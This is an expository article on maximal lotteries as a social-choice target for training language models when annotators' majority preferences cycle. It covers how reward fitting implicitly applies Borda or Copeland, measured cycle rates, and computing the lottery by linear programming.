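# Maximal lotteries for choosing a model output when majority preferences cycle

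## Pairwise judgments, majority cycles and what reward training does with them

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. In this field, a maximal lottery is a probability distribution over candidates that no rival beats on average. Some researchers have proposed it as a target for training language models when people disagree about the best output and no output wins a majority vote against every other.

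### What annotators compare

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt. Some are better than others, but nobody can write out a full rule for "better". People recognise a good answer far more easily than they can specify one in advance, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe. Developers therefore ask for comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate outputs and says which is better. (In some projects another model stands in for the person.)

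When every annotator has compared two outputs X and Y, the pairwise margin of X over Y is the share who prefer X minus the share who prefer Y. If 60% prefer X and 40% prefer Y, the margin of X over Y is 0.2, and the margin of Y over X is −0.2. X beats Y when the margin of X over Y is positive. An output that beats every other output is a Condorcet winner. A weak Condorcet winner doesn't lose to any other output but may tie with some.

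There may be no Condorcet winner at all. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with three people and three colours, red (R), blue (B) and green (G):

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | R | G | B |
| Second | B | R | G |
| Third | G | B | R |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but together the rankings produce a majority cycle. Ana and Bob prefer R to B, Ana and Carla prefer B to G, and Bob and Carla prefer G to R. Each majority is two votes to one, a margin of one third. Whichever colour a model names, two of the three people prefer the same alternative.

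The same reasoning would apply if the candidates were three replies to someone who asks whether to confront a colleague, instead of colours. One reply might be blunt, one gentle, and one might suggest waiting a week. How often majority preferences over real model outputs cycle is an empirical question, separate from what training does with a cycle.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to use such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a reference model, usually one they have already trained on text and then on examples of good answers. They draw pairs of outputs from it, and annotators label the pairs. Two training steps follow.

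First, the developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives each output to a given prompt a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(X preferred to Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The chance that one output is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% for the output that leads by one point, and about 88% for one that leads by two. Developers fit the scores by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable, which they do by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all recorded comparisons.

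In the second step they train the language model, which the literature calls the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. They do not let it chase the score freely. The objective is the average score minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

average r(y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the new model's distribution over outputs and π_ref the reference model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs drawn from the new model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. A large β makes the charge small. If the policy can take any shape at all, the best one has a simple formula:

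π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(β·r(y)).

If one output leads another by 0.05 points, training multiplies its relative odds by about 1.6 when β is 10 and by nearly 150 when β is 100. Because of this exponential, small errors in the scores can become large differences in behaviour, as Halpern and colleagues also note.

In the Bradley–Terry model, there is a single scale of quality, and annotators depart from it only by chance. This is reasonable for lapses of attention, but Ana, Bob and Carla disagree because they want different things. Fitting one score to their answers is then a way of counting their votes, whether or not anybody chose it as a voting method.

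### The voting rule inside the fit

In an idealised fit, reward training ranks outputs by an old rule, the Borda score, which is an output's average share of votes against a randomly drawn rival. The ranking matches exactly if the developers know the exact share of annotators on each side of every pair, they can give each output any score, and the best-fitting scores are finite.

The proof takes a few lines. Nudge the score of one output y upwards and ask how the loss changes. Each rival z contributes the difference

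σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y preferred to z),

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum these differences must average to zero, since otherwise a further nudge would improve the fit. So the average share that the fitted model predicts for y equals the average share y really gets, which is its Borda score. Now let f(t) be the predicted average share, against the whole field, of an output with score t (with a comparison of an output against itself counted as a tie). This is one and the same function for every output, and it rises strictly with t. An output therefore has the higher fitted score exactly when it has the higher Borda score.

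The equation at the centre of this argument comes from Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the Borda result to RLHF in *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*. Their "hidden context" is anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator was.

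The fit matches averages, so it can score the loser of a majority vote above the winner. This never happens when the same procedure is fitted to one pair alone. If a share η of annotators prefers X to Y, the best score difference for that pair is log(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when X has the majority. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) distinguishes the single pair, where the fit respects the majority, from the pooled data, where it behaves like Borda. The fit can go against a majority in the pooled data because one set of scores has to serve all the pairs.

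### Five people and three colours

A second example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues shows the size of the effect. Two people rank the colours R-G-B and three rank them B-R-G. B is the first choice of a majority, so it beats both R and G by three votes to two and is the Condorcet winner.

The Borda score counts the votes each output wins across all contests. R gets two votes against B and all five against G, for a total of 7. B gets three votes against each of the others, for a total of 6. G gets two votes against B and none against R, for a total of 2. R therefore ranks first, with an average vote share of 70%, compared with 60% for B and 20% for G.

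Solving the conditions from the proof gives scores of about 1.55 for R, 1.24 for B and 0 for G. Setting the fitted model's predictions beside the actual votes shows where the majority went:

| Contest | Actual share for the first colour | Share the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| R against B | 40% | 58% |
| R against G | 100% | 82% |
| B against G | 60% | 78% |

R's unanimous win over G requires a large gap between their scores, while B's 60% win over G requires only a modest one. The only scores that balance all the averages put R above B, so the predicted share of people who prefer B to R is 42%, although the actual share is 60%.

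People can reasonably disagree about whether this is a mistake. Two people rank B last and nobody ranks R last, and a defender of Borda would say that wide acceptability should count for something. G's effect on the result is harder to defend. If G is removed, the same five people, with the same opinions of R and B, give B the higher score.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran both versions on Gemma 2 2b, a small open model from Google. They asked it for its favourite colour, and generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and one member of the population and recording that person's choice. They then fitted a reward model and trained the policy on it without a KL penalty. The trained model named R almost every time when all three colours were available, but almost never when the only options were R and B. This is a toy experiment with synthetic voters and one-word answers, and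 the lack of a KL penalty makes the outcome starker than it would be in a deployed system. Still, it confirms that the Borda result holds in an actual training run, at least when there are few candidates and the reward model can score them separately.

Reward training matches Borda less closely in larger systems. A reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so it cannot change one output's score without changing others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward restricted to a linear function of the output's features cannot reproduce the Borda ranking in general. Such a reward can even rank an output below one that every annotator likes less, which Borda never does. It is safer to treat reward training as an approximation of Borda.

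### Taking majority labels first

A simple way to stop R from winning is to ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's answer before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this because they regard the minority's labels as noise. Every share is then 0 or 1, so an output's average share is the fraction of contests it wins. The voting rule therefore becomes Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by contests won and ignores the size of each win. In the five-person example, B comes first with two wins, ahead of R with one and G with none. A Condorcet winner always comes first under this rule, because it wins every contest and no other output can.

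Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that, in practice, usually at most one person labels each pair. The recorded shares are then 0 or 1 even though no vote was taken, and the fit again follows Copeland. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well despite theoretical objections.

That explanation needs some caution, because the winner among the recorded labels may not be the winner in the population. Suppose that in the five-person example a different randomly chosen person labels each pair. R is sure to beat G. B, the true Condorcet winner, wins both of its contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. R beats B, and so beats everything in the data, with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, B beats R, R beats G and G beats B, a cycle that the population does not have. If one person labels all three pairs, there is no false cycle, but the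 labels only give that person's ranking. A reward model that generalises across many similar prompts may also average the single labels into shares, which would move the fit back towards Borda.

Nor does Copeland's rule do anything for Ana, Bob and Carla. Each colour wins one contest and loses one, and all three tie.

### Why one score must break the cycle

No fitting method can assign R, B and G one score each and agree with all three majorities. R's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than G's, and G's higher than R's, which is impossible.

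Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, express the same fact in terms of the Bradley–Terry model. A two-thirds majority corresponds to a score difference of log 2, about 0.69. Three such majorities in a cycle require differences that add up to 3 log 2, about 2.1, but the score differences around any closed loop add up to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. Neither more data nor a more expressive reward model resolves this conflict. A more expressive model can even reveal the cycle by distinguishing all three outputs when a cruder model might have treated two of them as the same.

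When the cycle is perfectly even, the best fit gives all three colours the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong each time. If the scores differ, they produce a ranking that contradicts at least one majority result. Of the six possible orders of R, B and G, three contradict one result and three contradict two.

Training can arrive at one of these orders rather than another for reasons unrelated to what people prefer, such as chance in the sample of comparisons. With 2,048 random comparisons, each colour appears in about 1,365, and chance alone will typically shift its share of wins by a percentage point or so. That is enough to put one colour slightly ahead, and strong optimisation turns a slight lead into near certainty. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained their model on a cyclic population of three equal groups, it ended up naming green with probability one, a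 choice they describe as arbitrary.

The mix of outputs in the comparisons has a similar effect, and more data does not remove it. A Borda score is an average over rivals, so it depends on how often each rival appears. If Ana, Bob and Carla keep the same opinions but the reference model produces B half the time and R and G a quarter of the time each, the Borda scores are about 54% for R, 50% for B and 46% for G. R leads because the reference model often produces B, which R beats.

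A strong KL penalty keeps the trained policy closer to the reference model but does not resolve the cycle. If all three scores are equal, the formula for the trained policy gives the reference model's distribution, which reflects that model's training data and not the annotators' votes. If the scores differ slightly, the policy falls between that distribution and always choosing the accidental favourite.

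Unlike an election for a single office, training a language model can aim at a distribution as easily as at a winner, because the model already draws its outputs from a probability distribution. For the three colours, a probability of one third each seems the obvious choice, since each colour beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, and the votes give no reason to favour any of them. In most cycles, however, some majorities are larger than others, and there may be further outputs outside the cycle, so symmetry does not determine the probabilities. Training therefore needs a more general rule for choosing an output, or a distribution over outputs, when no output beats all the others.

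## How often majorities over model outputs cycle

When one output beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery picks it with probability one, as would any voting rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. The lottery differs from those rules only when there is no such winner, so its practical value depends on how often that happens. One theorem implies that cycles are almost certain for language models, while most measured rates are low. The theorem and the measurements can both be right because they concern very different numbers of outputs and annotators.

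### Cycles that leave a winner standing

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (later published at ICML 2026), work out exactly which majority preferences a reward model can represent. They require only that X score higher than Y whenever a majority prefers X to Y. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so the result covers far more than the Bradley–Terry model. If no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. The example of Ana, Bob and Carla showed why a cycle rules them out. If there is no cycle, some output loses to no other. That output can get the highest score, the output that loses to none of the rest can get the next highest, and so on.

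To detect a cycle, we only need to look for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

A majority cycle may not affect which output is chosen, even if no reward model can represent it. In one of the paper's examples, 51% prefer X to Y, 51% prefer Y to Z, and 54% prefer Z to X. A fourth output, W, beats all three with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. No scores can reproduce all these majorities, but W is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always chooses it.

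Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a model toward the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to produce the preferred output. Without a KL penalty, that equilibrium is a maximal lottery. Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no ties, it mixes several outputs if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. Without a Condorcet winner, every output loses to some other output, so an opponent could beat a model that always gave the same one. A mixture must contain at least three outputs, since the better of two would beat any mixture of the pair.

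### What random rankings predict

The classical benchmark in social choice theory is called impartial culture. Each voter independently draws a ranking of the options, and every ranking is equally likely. With three voters and three options, there is no Condorcet winner 5.6% of the time, and this rises to about 8.8% as the number of voters grows without limit. Adding options matters much more, as simulations with 25 voters show:

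| Options | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

Nobody thinks people rank answers at random, and Liu and colleagues use a more general assumption, the Luce model. Each output i has a positive weight λ_i. A labeler fills first place by drawing an output with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the remaining outputs in the same way, and so on to the end. Labelers draw their rankings independently of one another. Equal weights give impartial culture. The weights may differ, but they must stay between two fixed positive bounds however many outputs there are. With n outputs and at least three labelers,

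P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of labelers and the bounds, but not on n.

The outputs can be divided into separate groups of three. In this model the groups are independent and each has at least some fixed chance of cycling, so the chance that none of them cycles falls exponentially as the number of outputs grows. With three labelers and equal weights, each group cycles with probability 1/18. Thirty outputs therefore contain a cycle with probability at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%, and 300 outputs with probability above 99%. The actual probabilities are higher because this calculation ignores triples that mix outputs from different groups.

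Such a cycle could be anywhere in the ranking, but the chance of a Condorcet winner also goes to zero. For m labelers it shrinks like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is 1/√n for three labelers, so four times as many outputs means roughly half the chance of a winner. For an even number of labelers it is 1/n. The lottery would then almost always mix.

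### How well the model fits annotators

In the Luce model, each output i has a weight λ_i, and a labeler prefers output i to output j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so the labelers share a standard of quality. If the weights differ and the panel is large enough, the majority prefers the output with the larger weight in every pair, and the cycles disappear. The cycles in the theorem therefore come from having few labelers and many outputs, and are not evidence that groups of people want different things.

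If three outputs have weights 4, 2 and 1, the majority preferences of three labelers cycle about 2.5% of the time, and the rate falls towards zero as the number of labelers grows. If the weights are equal, the rate is 5.6% with three labelers and rises to 8.8% as the number grows.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of fixed bounds. As more outputs are added within the same range of quality, many of them must be nearly equal. This is plausible for repeated samples from one good model, but much less so for a handful of answers where one is clearly best. The independence assumption is more doubtful. Someone who likes one blunt reply will probably like its paraphrases too, but a Luce labeler ranks similar outputs as if they were unrelated.

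The result on winners describes what happens as the number of outputs grows without bound. Even with three labelers and equal weights, the explicit upper bound on the chance of a winner drops below one only at around 10^30 outputs. The paper's simulations already match the predicted rate with 100 to 400 outputs, but they gave every output the same weight except one, which had at most about 1.65 times the weight of the others. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice labelers usually rank only a few responses.

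### Why elections rarely cycle

Elections, by contrast, have few candidates and many voters. Of the 1,070 Scottish council elections in *BallotRank* (2026), 1,056 (98.7%) had a Condorcet winner. Andrew Myers, who runs an online polling service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Small and large polls may concern different kinds of question, but we would expect such a fall if most cycles in small groups arose by chance.

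Political preferences also have some structure that prevents cycles. If candidates lie along a line from left to right and each voter prefers whoever is closer, the candidate closest to the median voter beats the rest. Majority preferences over replies that differ only in bluntness might avoid cycles for the same reason, but cycles can occur when replies also differ in length, caution and accuracy. The low rate of cycles in elections is therefore weak evidence about how often they occur with model outputs.

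### Three sources of apparent cycles

A cycle in recorded judgments reflects what the population wants only if it comes from a real conflict between groups. Cycles can also come from an inconsistent judge or a panel that is too small.

People are often inconsistent when they compare model answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person has a stable leaning on each pair and follows it with the same probability every time, that probability is about 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A person with a consistent underlying ranking would then appear to cycle on 16% of triples. Five such people with the same ranking would still produce a majority cycle on about 5% of triples, and 25 would almost never do so.

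Adding annotators does not help if their errors are biased in the same direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Adding annotators does not remove a cycle caused by disagreement between groups. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a population with three types of annotator, whose rankings follow the same pattern as Ana's, Bob's and Carla's. Majorities cycle whenever each type makes up less than half of the population. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, for instance, a random panel of three reveals the cycle only if it includes one annotator of each type, which has a probability of 21%. In any other panel, at least two annotators are of the same type, and their favourite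 wins. Small panels can therefore hide real cycles as well as create false ones.

### Cycles in judgments by language models

Most measurements for text use one model as the judge, so they measure that model's inconsistency. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judges compare three models' answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, and the rate was highest when the three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each of the three comparisons. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no cycle remained among the models.

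*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tests four more recent judges on summaries of 200 news articles, with four triples of summaries per article. The count includes a triple only if the judge chose the same winner in both orders of presentation for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these triples cycled. But this filter left only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, and it probably removed many of the close contests, where cycles are most likely. The result therefore shows that firm preferences rarely cycle, but it is little evidence about weaker ones.

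Even a cycle from a single model may have a cause other than noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that repeated answers from one model may be a mixture of several consistent orderings. Those answers could then cycle for the same reason as the votes of Ana, Bob and Carla. Such a cycle would still reflect the judge, so developers who use model judges in place of people could not conclude from it that their users' preferences conflict.

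### Cycles when several people compare several outputs

The measurements closest to what a maximal lottery requires come from images and video. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited two groups of five professional designers. The designers in each group ranked four generated images per prompt, with 80 prompts for each of nine criteria. Each group's majority preferences cycled on 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and on 15% for overall preference in both groups. Random rankings would produce cycles on 21%. When Zhu and colleagues drew panels of five people and sets of four items from other datasets for comparison, the rate was 6.0% for photo-style images, 10.7% for sushi and 14.6% for films.

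These figures count every cycle, including cycles among images that all lose to a Condorcet winner. With five random rankings of four images, about 14% of prompts would have no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet winner still exists in a third of the random cases with a cycle. If the same proportion held for the designers' overall preferences, the lottery would randomize between images on about one prompt in ten.

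Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ordering and that there are no factions, arguing that factions would push the rate of cycles above random. A weak common ordering is a reasonable conclusion, although for five of the nine criteria the rate was not significantly below random. But the results don't rule out factions, because two factions with exactly opposite rankings produce no cycles, since the larger one wins every vote. Factions cause cycles only when there are at least three of them, suitably opposed and none too large. With five designers per prompt, nobody can tell whether a particular cycle would persist in a larger group.

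*TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected rankings from nine annotators for 394 video requests, with about eight videos per request. Majority preferences cycled in 7% of requests. In one of these, three annotators accepted every video, each had a different favourite, and the three favourites formed a cycle. This matches the example of Ana, Bob and Carla with real outputs, though three people are too few to show that a wider public is divided in the same way. Ties were a more common obstacle than cycles, since only 58% of requests had a single top video by average vote share.

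In the same study, two annotators preferred the same video 83% to 85% of the time when either had rejected one of the videos. When both videos were free of defects, agreement fell to between 57% and 62%, close to chance. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three annotators judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one response. Annotators share standards that rule out bad outputs but don't determine which good output is best. Cycles could therefore become more common as models improve and produce fewer bad outputs.

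Human votes about text also show some evidence of cycles beyond sampling noise. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. It measures the share of variation in the votes' log odds that no set of scores can reproduce. This share was 4.2%, while noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and a share this high less than 1% of the time. The effect is small, and because it concerns whole models, with votes pooled over many prompts and visitors, it does not show how often answers to a single prompt cycle.

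Some much higher figures don't measure how often majorities over model outputs cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test, but its "voters" are metrics such as accuracy, speed and length. It counts a subject if any three metrics produce a cycle among any three models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses datasets deliberately built to contain many cycles by changing the comparison criterion from one pair to the next.

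Little is still known about how often majority preferences cycle when people compare several responses to the same prompt. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the text datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have several annotators per pair but only two responses per prompt, so they cannot contain cycles. Measuring the rate properly would require at least three responses per prompt, votes on every pair, and far more annotators than usual. If 55% of people prefer one response to another, a panel needs about 400 annotators for the expected result to be two standard errors from a tie.

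## How a maximal lottery is computed from pairwise margins

A maximal lottery can be computed from the pairwise margins alone. Suppose that 100 annotators rank three candidate outputs, A, B and C, as follows:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A-B-C |
| 30 | B-C-A |
| 25 | C-A-B |
| 15 | A-C-B |

A beats B by 70 votes to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 55 to 45. Majority preferences cycle, as they did for Ana, Bob and Carla, but the margins now differ (0.4, 0.2 and 0.1), so we can no longer find the lottery by symmetry.

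### A game with margins as payoffs

Two players each name an output without seeing the other's choice. If the first player names X and the second names Y, the second pays the first the margin of X over Y, written M(X, Y). If the margin is negative, the first player pays instead. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both players have the same options and payoffs. In a majority cycle, a player who draws an output at random is harder to beat than one who always names the same output.

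If the first player draws from a distribution p and the second from a distribution q, the first player's average payoff is the expected margin

M(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · M(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of outputs. A maximal lottery is a distribution p for which M(p, q) ≥ 0 whatever q is. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, call such lotteries "probabilistic Condorcet winners", since they lose on average to no other lottery. To check this, it is enough to test p against each single output, because the margin against a mixture is an average of the margins against its parts.

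The condition can also be stated in terms of win rates. If we draw one output from p and one from q and ask a random annotator which is better, tossing a coin if the two are the same, the output from p wins with probability 1/2 + M(p, q)/2. A maximal lottery therefore wins at least half the time against any fixed output or mixture of outputs. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation to compare whole language models instead of single outputs.

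In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen (2010) treat the two players as voting rules that see the same ballots and each name a winner. A rule that draws its winner from a maximal lottery is optimal in this game because no other rule produces winners that voters prefer, on average, to its own.

Germain Kreweras first described these lotteries in 1965. Peter Fishburn independently proposed them in 1984 and studied them in more detail. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered them several times. Some machine learning papers call them "von Neumann winners", after John von Neumann, whose theorem guarantees that one exists.

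### Why there is always a maximal lottery

The minimax theorem of 1928 states that every finite zero-sum game has a value v. The first player has a strategy that secures an average payoff of at least v, and the second player has a strategy that limits the first player's average payoff to at most v. The theorem is distinct from the minimax voting rule, which picks the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest.

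In the margin game, M(Y, X) = −M(X, Y), a property called skew-symmetry. It puts both players in the same position, so the best average payoff each can secure is the same. If this payoff is v for the first player, it is −v for the second, because the two payoffs add up to zero. Hence v = −v, so v = 0. The first player's best strategy therefore secures an average payoff of at least zero whatever the second player does, as the definition of a maximal lottery requires.

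The argument doesn't use the rankings themselves, so a maximal lottery exists even if individual annotators contradict themselves, as long as every pair has a margin.

### The linear program

To find the lottery, choose the probabilities p(x) and a number v so as to

maximise v,

subject to Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ v for every output y, where the sum runs over x,

with all p(x) ≥ 0 and Σ p(x) = 1.

This is a linear program: the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems in time polynomial in the number of outputs. The best v is always zero, so any p that satisfies the constraints with v = 0 is a maximal lottery. For the 100 annotators, the constraints are

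- against A: 0.1 · p(C) − 0.4 · p(B) ≥ 0
- against B: 0.4 · p(A) − 0.2 · p(C) ≥ 0
- against C: 0.2 · p(B) − 0.1 · p(A) ≥ 0

The first gives p(C) ≥ 4p(B), the third gives 4p(B) ≥ 2p(A), and the second gives 2p(A) ≥ p(C). This chain begins and ends with p(C), so all three quantities are equal. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the only solution is 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C.

The next table is a check on the result. Each row shows the drawn output's margin over a fixed rival, and the last column shows the probability-weighted average.

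| Rival | A drawn (2/7) | B drawn (1/7) | C drawn (4/7) | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |
| B | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The same steps show that, in any three-way cycle, each output's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore proportional to 0.2 (the margin between B and C), 0.1 (between A and C) and 0.4 (between A and B). For Ana, Bob and Carla, all three margins are equal, so each colour gets probability one third.

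A maximal lottery always has an expected margin of zero against each output in its support, which explains the zeros in the last column. Any lottery's expected margin against itself is zero. That margin is an average of the lottery's margins against the outputs in its support, and if the lottery is maximal, none of those is negative, so they must all be zero. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) points out that once the support is known, the probabilities follow from a set of linear equations. With many outputs, most of the work in solving the linear program is finding the support.

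An output can be left out of the support even if it beats the one that the lottery draws most often. Suppose a fourth output, D, beats C by 55 to 45 but loses to both A and B by 60 to 40. The expected margin of the old lottery against D is

(2/7) · 0.2 + (1/7) · 0.2 − (4/7) · 0.1 ≈ 0.03.

This is positive, so the old lottery is still maximal and D gets probability zero.

Supports also tend to be small. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, simulated random electorates of 501 voters with 21 candidates and found an average support of 2.87 candidates. They expect smaller supports in real electorates, because Condorcet winners are more common there. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that for any fixed tolerance, there is a lottery that loses to no candidate by more than that tolerance on average,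 and whose support has a bounded size however many candidates there are. In zero-sum games generally, the bound has to grow with the logarithm of the number of options.

### Why C is the most likely draw

Most other ways of counting these votes favour A. Its Borda score is 57.5%, compared with 47.5% for C and 45% for B. The minimax rule also chooses A, because A's only defeat is the narrowest of the three. A has the most first places (45) and C has the fewest (25), but the lottery draws C 57% of the time and A only 29%.

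If a rival always names A, the lottery loses 0.4 when it draws B and gains 0.1 when it draws C, so it must draw C four times as often as B to break even. If the rival always names B, the lottery gains 0.4 when it draws A and loses 0.2 when it draws C, so it can draw C up to twice as often as A without losing on average. C is a safe choice mainly because the only output that beats it, B, loses heavily to A, so a small probability of A is enough to make B a poor reply.

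*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a process that illustrates this balance. An urn holds many balls, each labelled with a candidate. A random voter draws two balls, changes the label of the less preferred one to match the other, and puts both back. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label, so that no candidate disappears for good. If the urn is large and random relabelling is rare, the mix of labels stays close to a maximal lottery most of the time. In the running example, B beats C, but C would be common in the urn because A keeps B scarce.

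If A beat B by 80 to 20 instead of 70 to 30, and the other two results stayed the same, A's probability would fall from 2/7 to 2/9 and C's would rise to 2/3. The probabilities therefore don't measure how good each candidate is. Rivest and Shen note that the method is not monotonic, which means that a candidate can become less likely to win when a voter ranks it higher.

In a more extreme example from Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 49 of 100 voters rank three candidates c-a-b, 48 rank them a-b-c, and 3 rank them b-c-a. So 97 voters prefer a to b, c beats a 52 to 48, and b beats c 51 to 49. The rule for three-way cycles gives c 94%, b 4% and a 2%. The lottery draws b twice as often as a, even though nearly all voters prefer a to b and a is the Borda winner.

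This makes it risky to rank items by their probability in the maximal lottery. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking problem* (2025) includes a method that ranks them this way. In the last example, that method would place b above a. It would also tie all items outside the support, since each has probability zero, however much they differ.

### Always choosing the likeliest output

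A developer who dislikes randomness might compute the lottery and then always use its most likely output. Rivest and Shen propose this as a variant of their voting system, but they note that it cannot be proved optimal because it is deterministic. The most likely output also may not be the one with the smallest worst defeat. In the running example, the most likely output is C, which loses to B by 60 to 40, while A's only defeat is by 55 to 45.

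The variant did well in simulations, though. Rivest and Shen generated 10,000 elections, each with 100 voters and five candidates, and compared the winners chosen by seven voting systems. On average, the likeliest candidate beat the winner under each of the five standard rules, including Borda and minimax, by a larger margin than the lottery's draw did. For instance, the likeliest candidate's average lead over Borda's winner was about 0.5 votes in 100, and the lottery's was about 0.25. The simulation did not test the worst case, because none of those rules is designed to pick a candidate who beats the likeliest one. The lottery's guarantee covers every possible rival, including such a candidate.

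### Ties and near-ties

The lottery is unique whenever an odd number of annotators compare every pair and nobody declares a tie. Each difference in votes is then odd, and Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997) proved in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* that a game with such payoffs has exactly one equilibrium. Dividing all the differences by the number of annotators to get margins doesn't affect this result. With an even number of annotators, as in the running example, the lottery may still be unique but isn't guaranteed to be.

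If two lotteries are maximal, any mixture of them is too, so there are infinitely many. The simplest case is a 50–50 split between two outputs, where every distribution over the pair is maximal. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that such cases are negligible in the sense that an arbitrarily small change in the vote shares is enough to leave only one maximal lottery. But they are not rare in small electorates. The maximal lottery was unique in only 77% of Rivest and Shen's simulated elections, which used random points on a sphere as voters and candidates, making contests close and exact ties common.

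A close contest can matter a great deal even if it isn't tied. Suppose some of the annotators who rank the outputs B-C-A change their minds and rank them B-A-C. This affects only the contest between C and A:

| Annotators who switch | C against A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55–45 | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 4 | 51–49 | 32% | 3% | 65% |
| 5 | 50–50 | 33% to 100% | 0% | the rest |
| 6 | 49–51 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

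Between the second row and the last, two of the 100 annotators change their minds, and the probability of drawing A rises from a third to 1. At the exact tie, every lottery between these extremes is maximal.

The same jump can occur when the mix of annotators changes, even if nobody's opinion does. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. With the margins in the example, raising the share of English speakers from 49% to 51% raises model 1's probability from about one half to 1. A few hundred annotators are too few to distinguish these two populations reliably, so near such a tie the computed lottery may be far from the one the whole population would produce.

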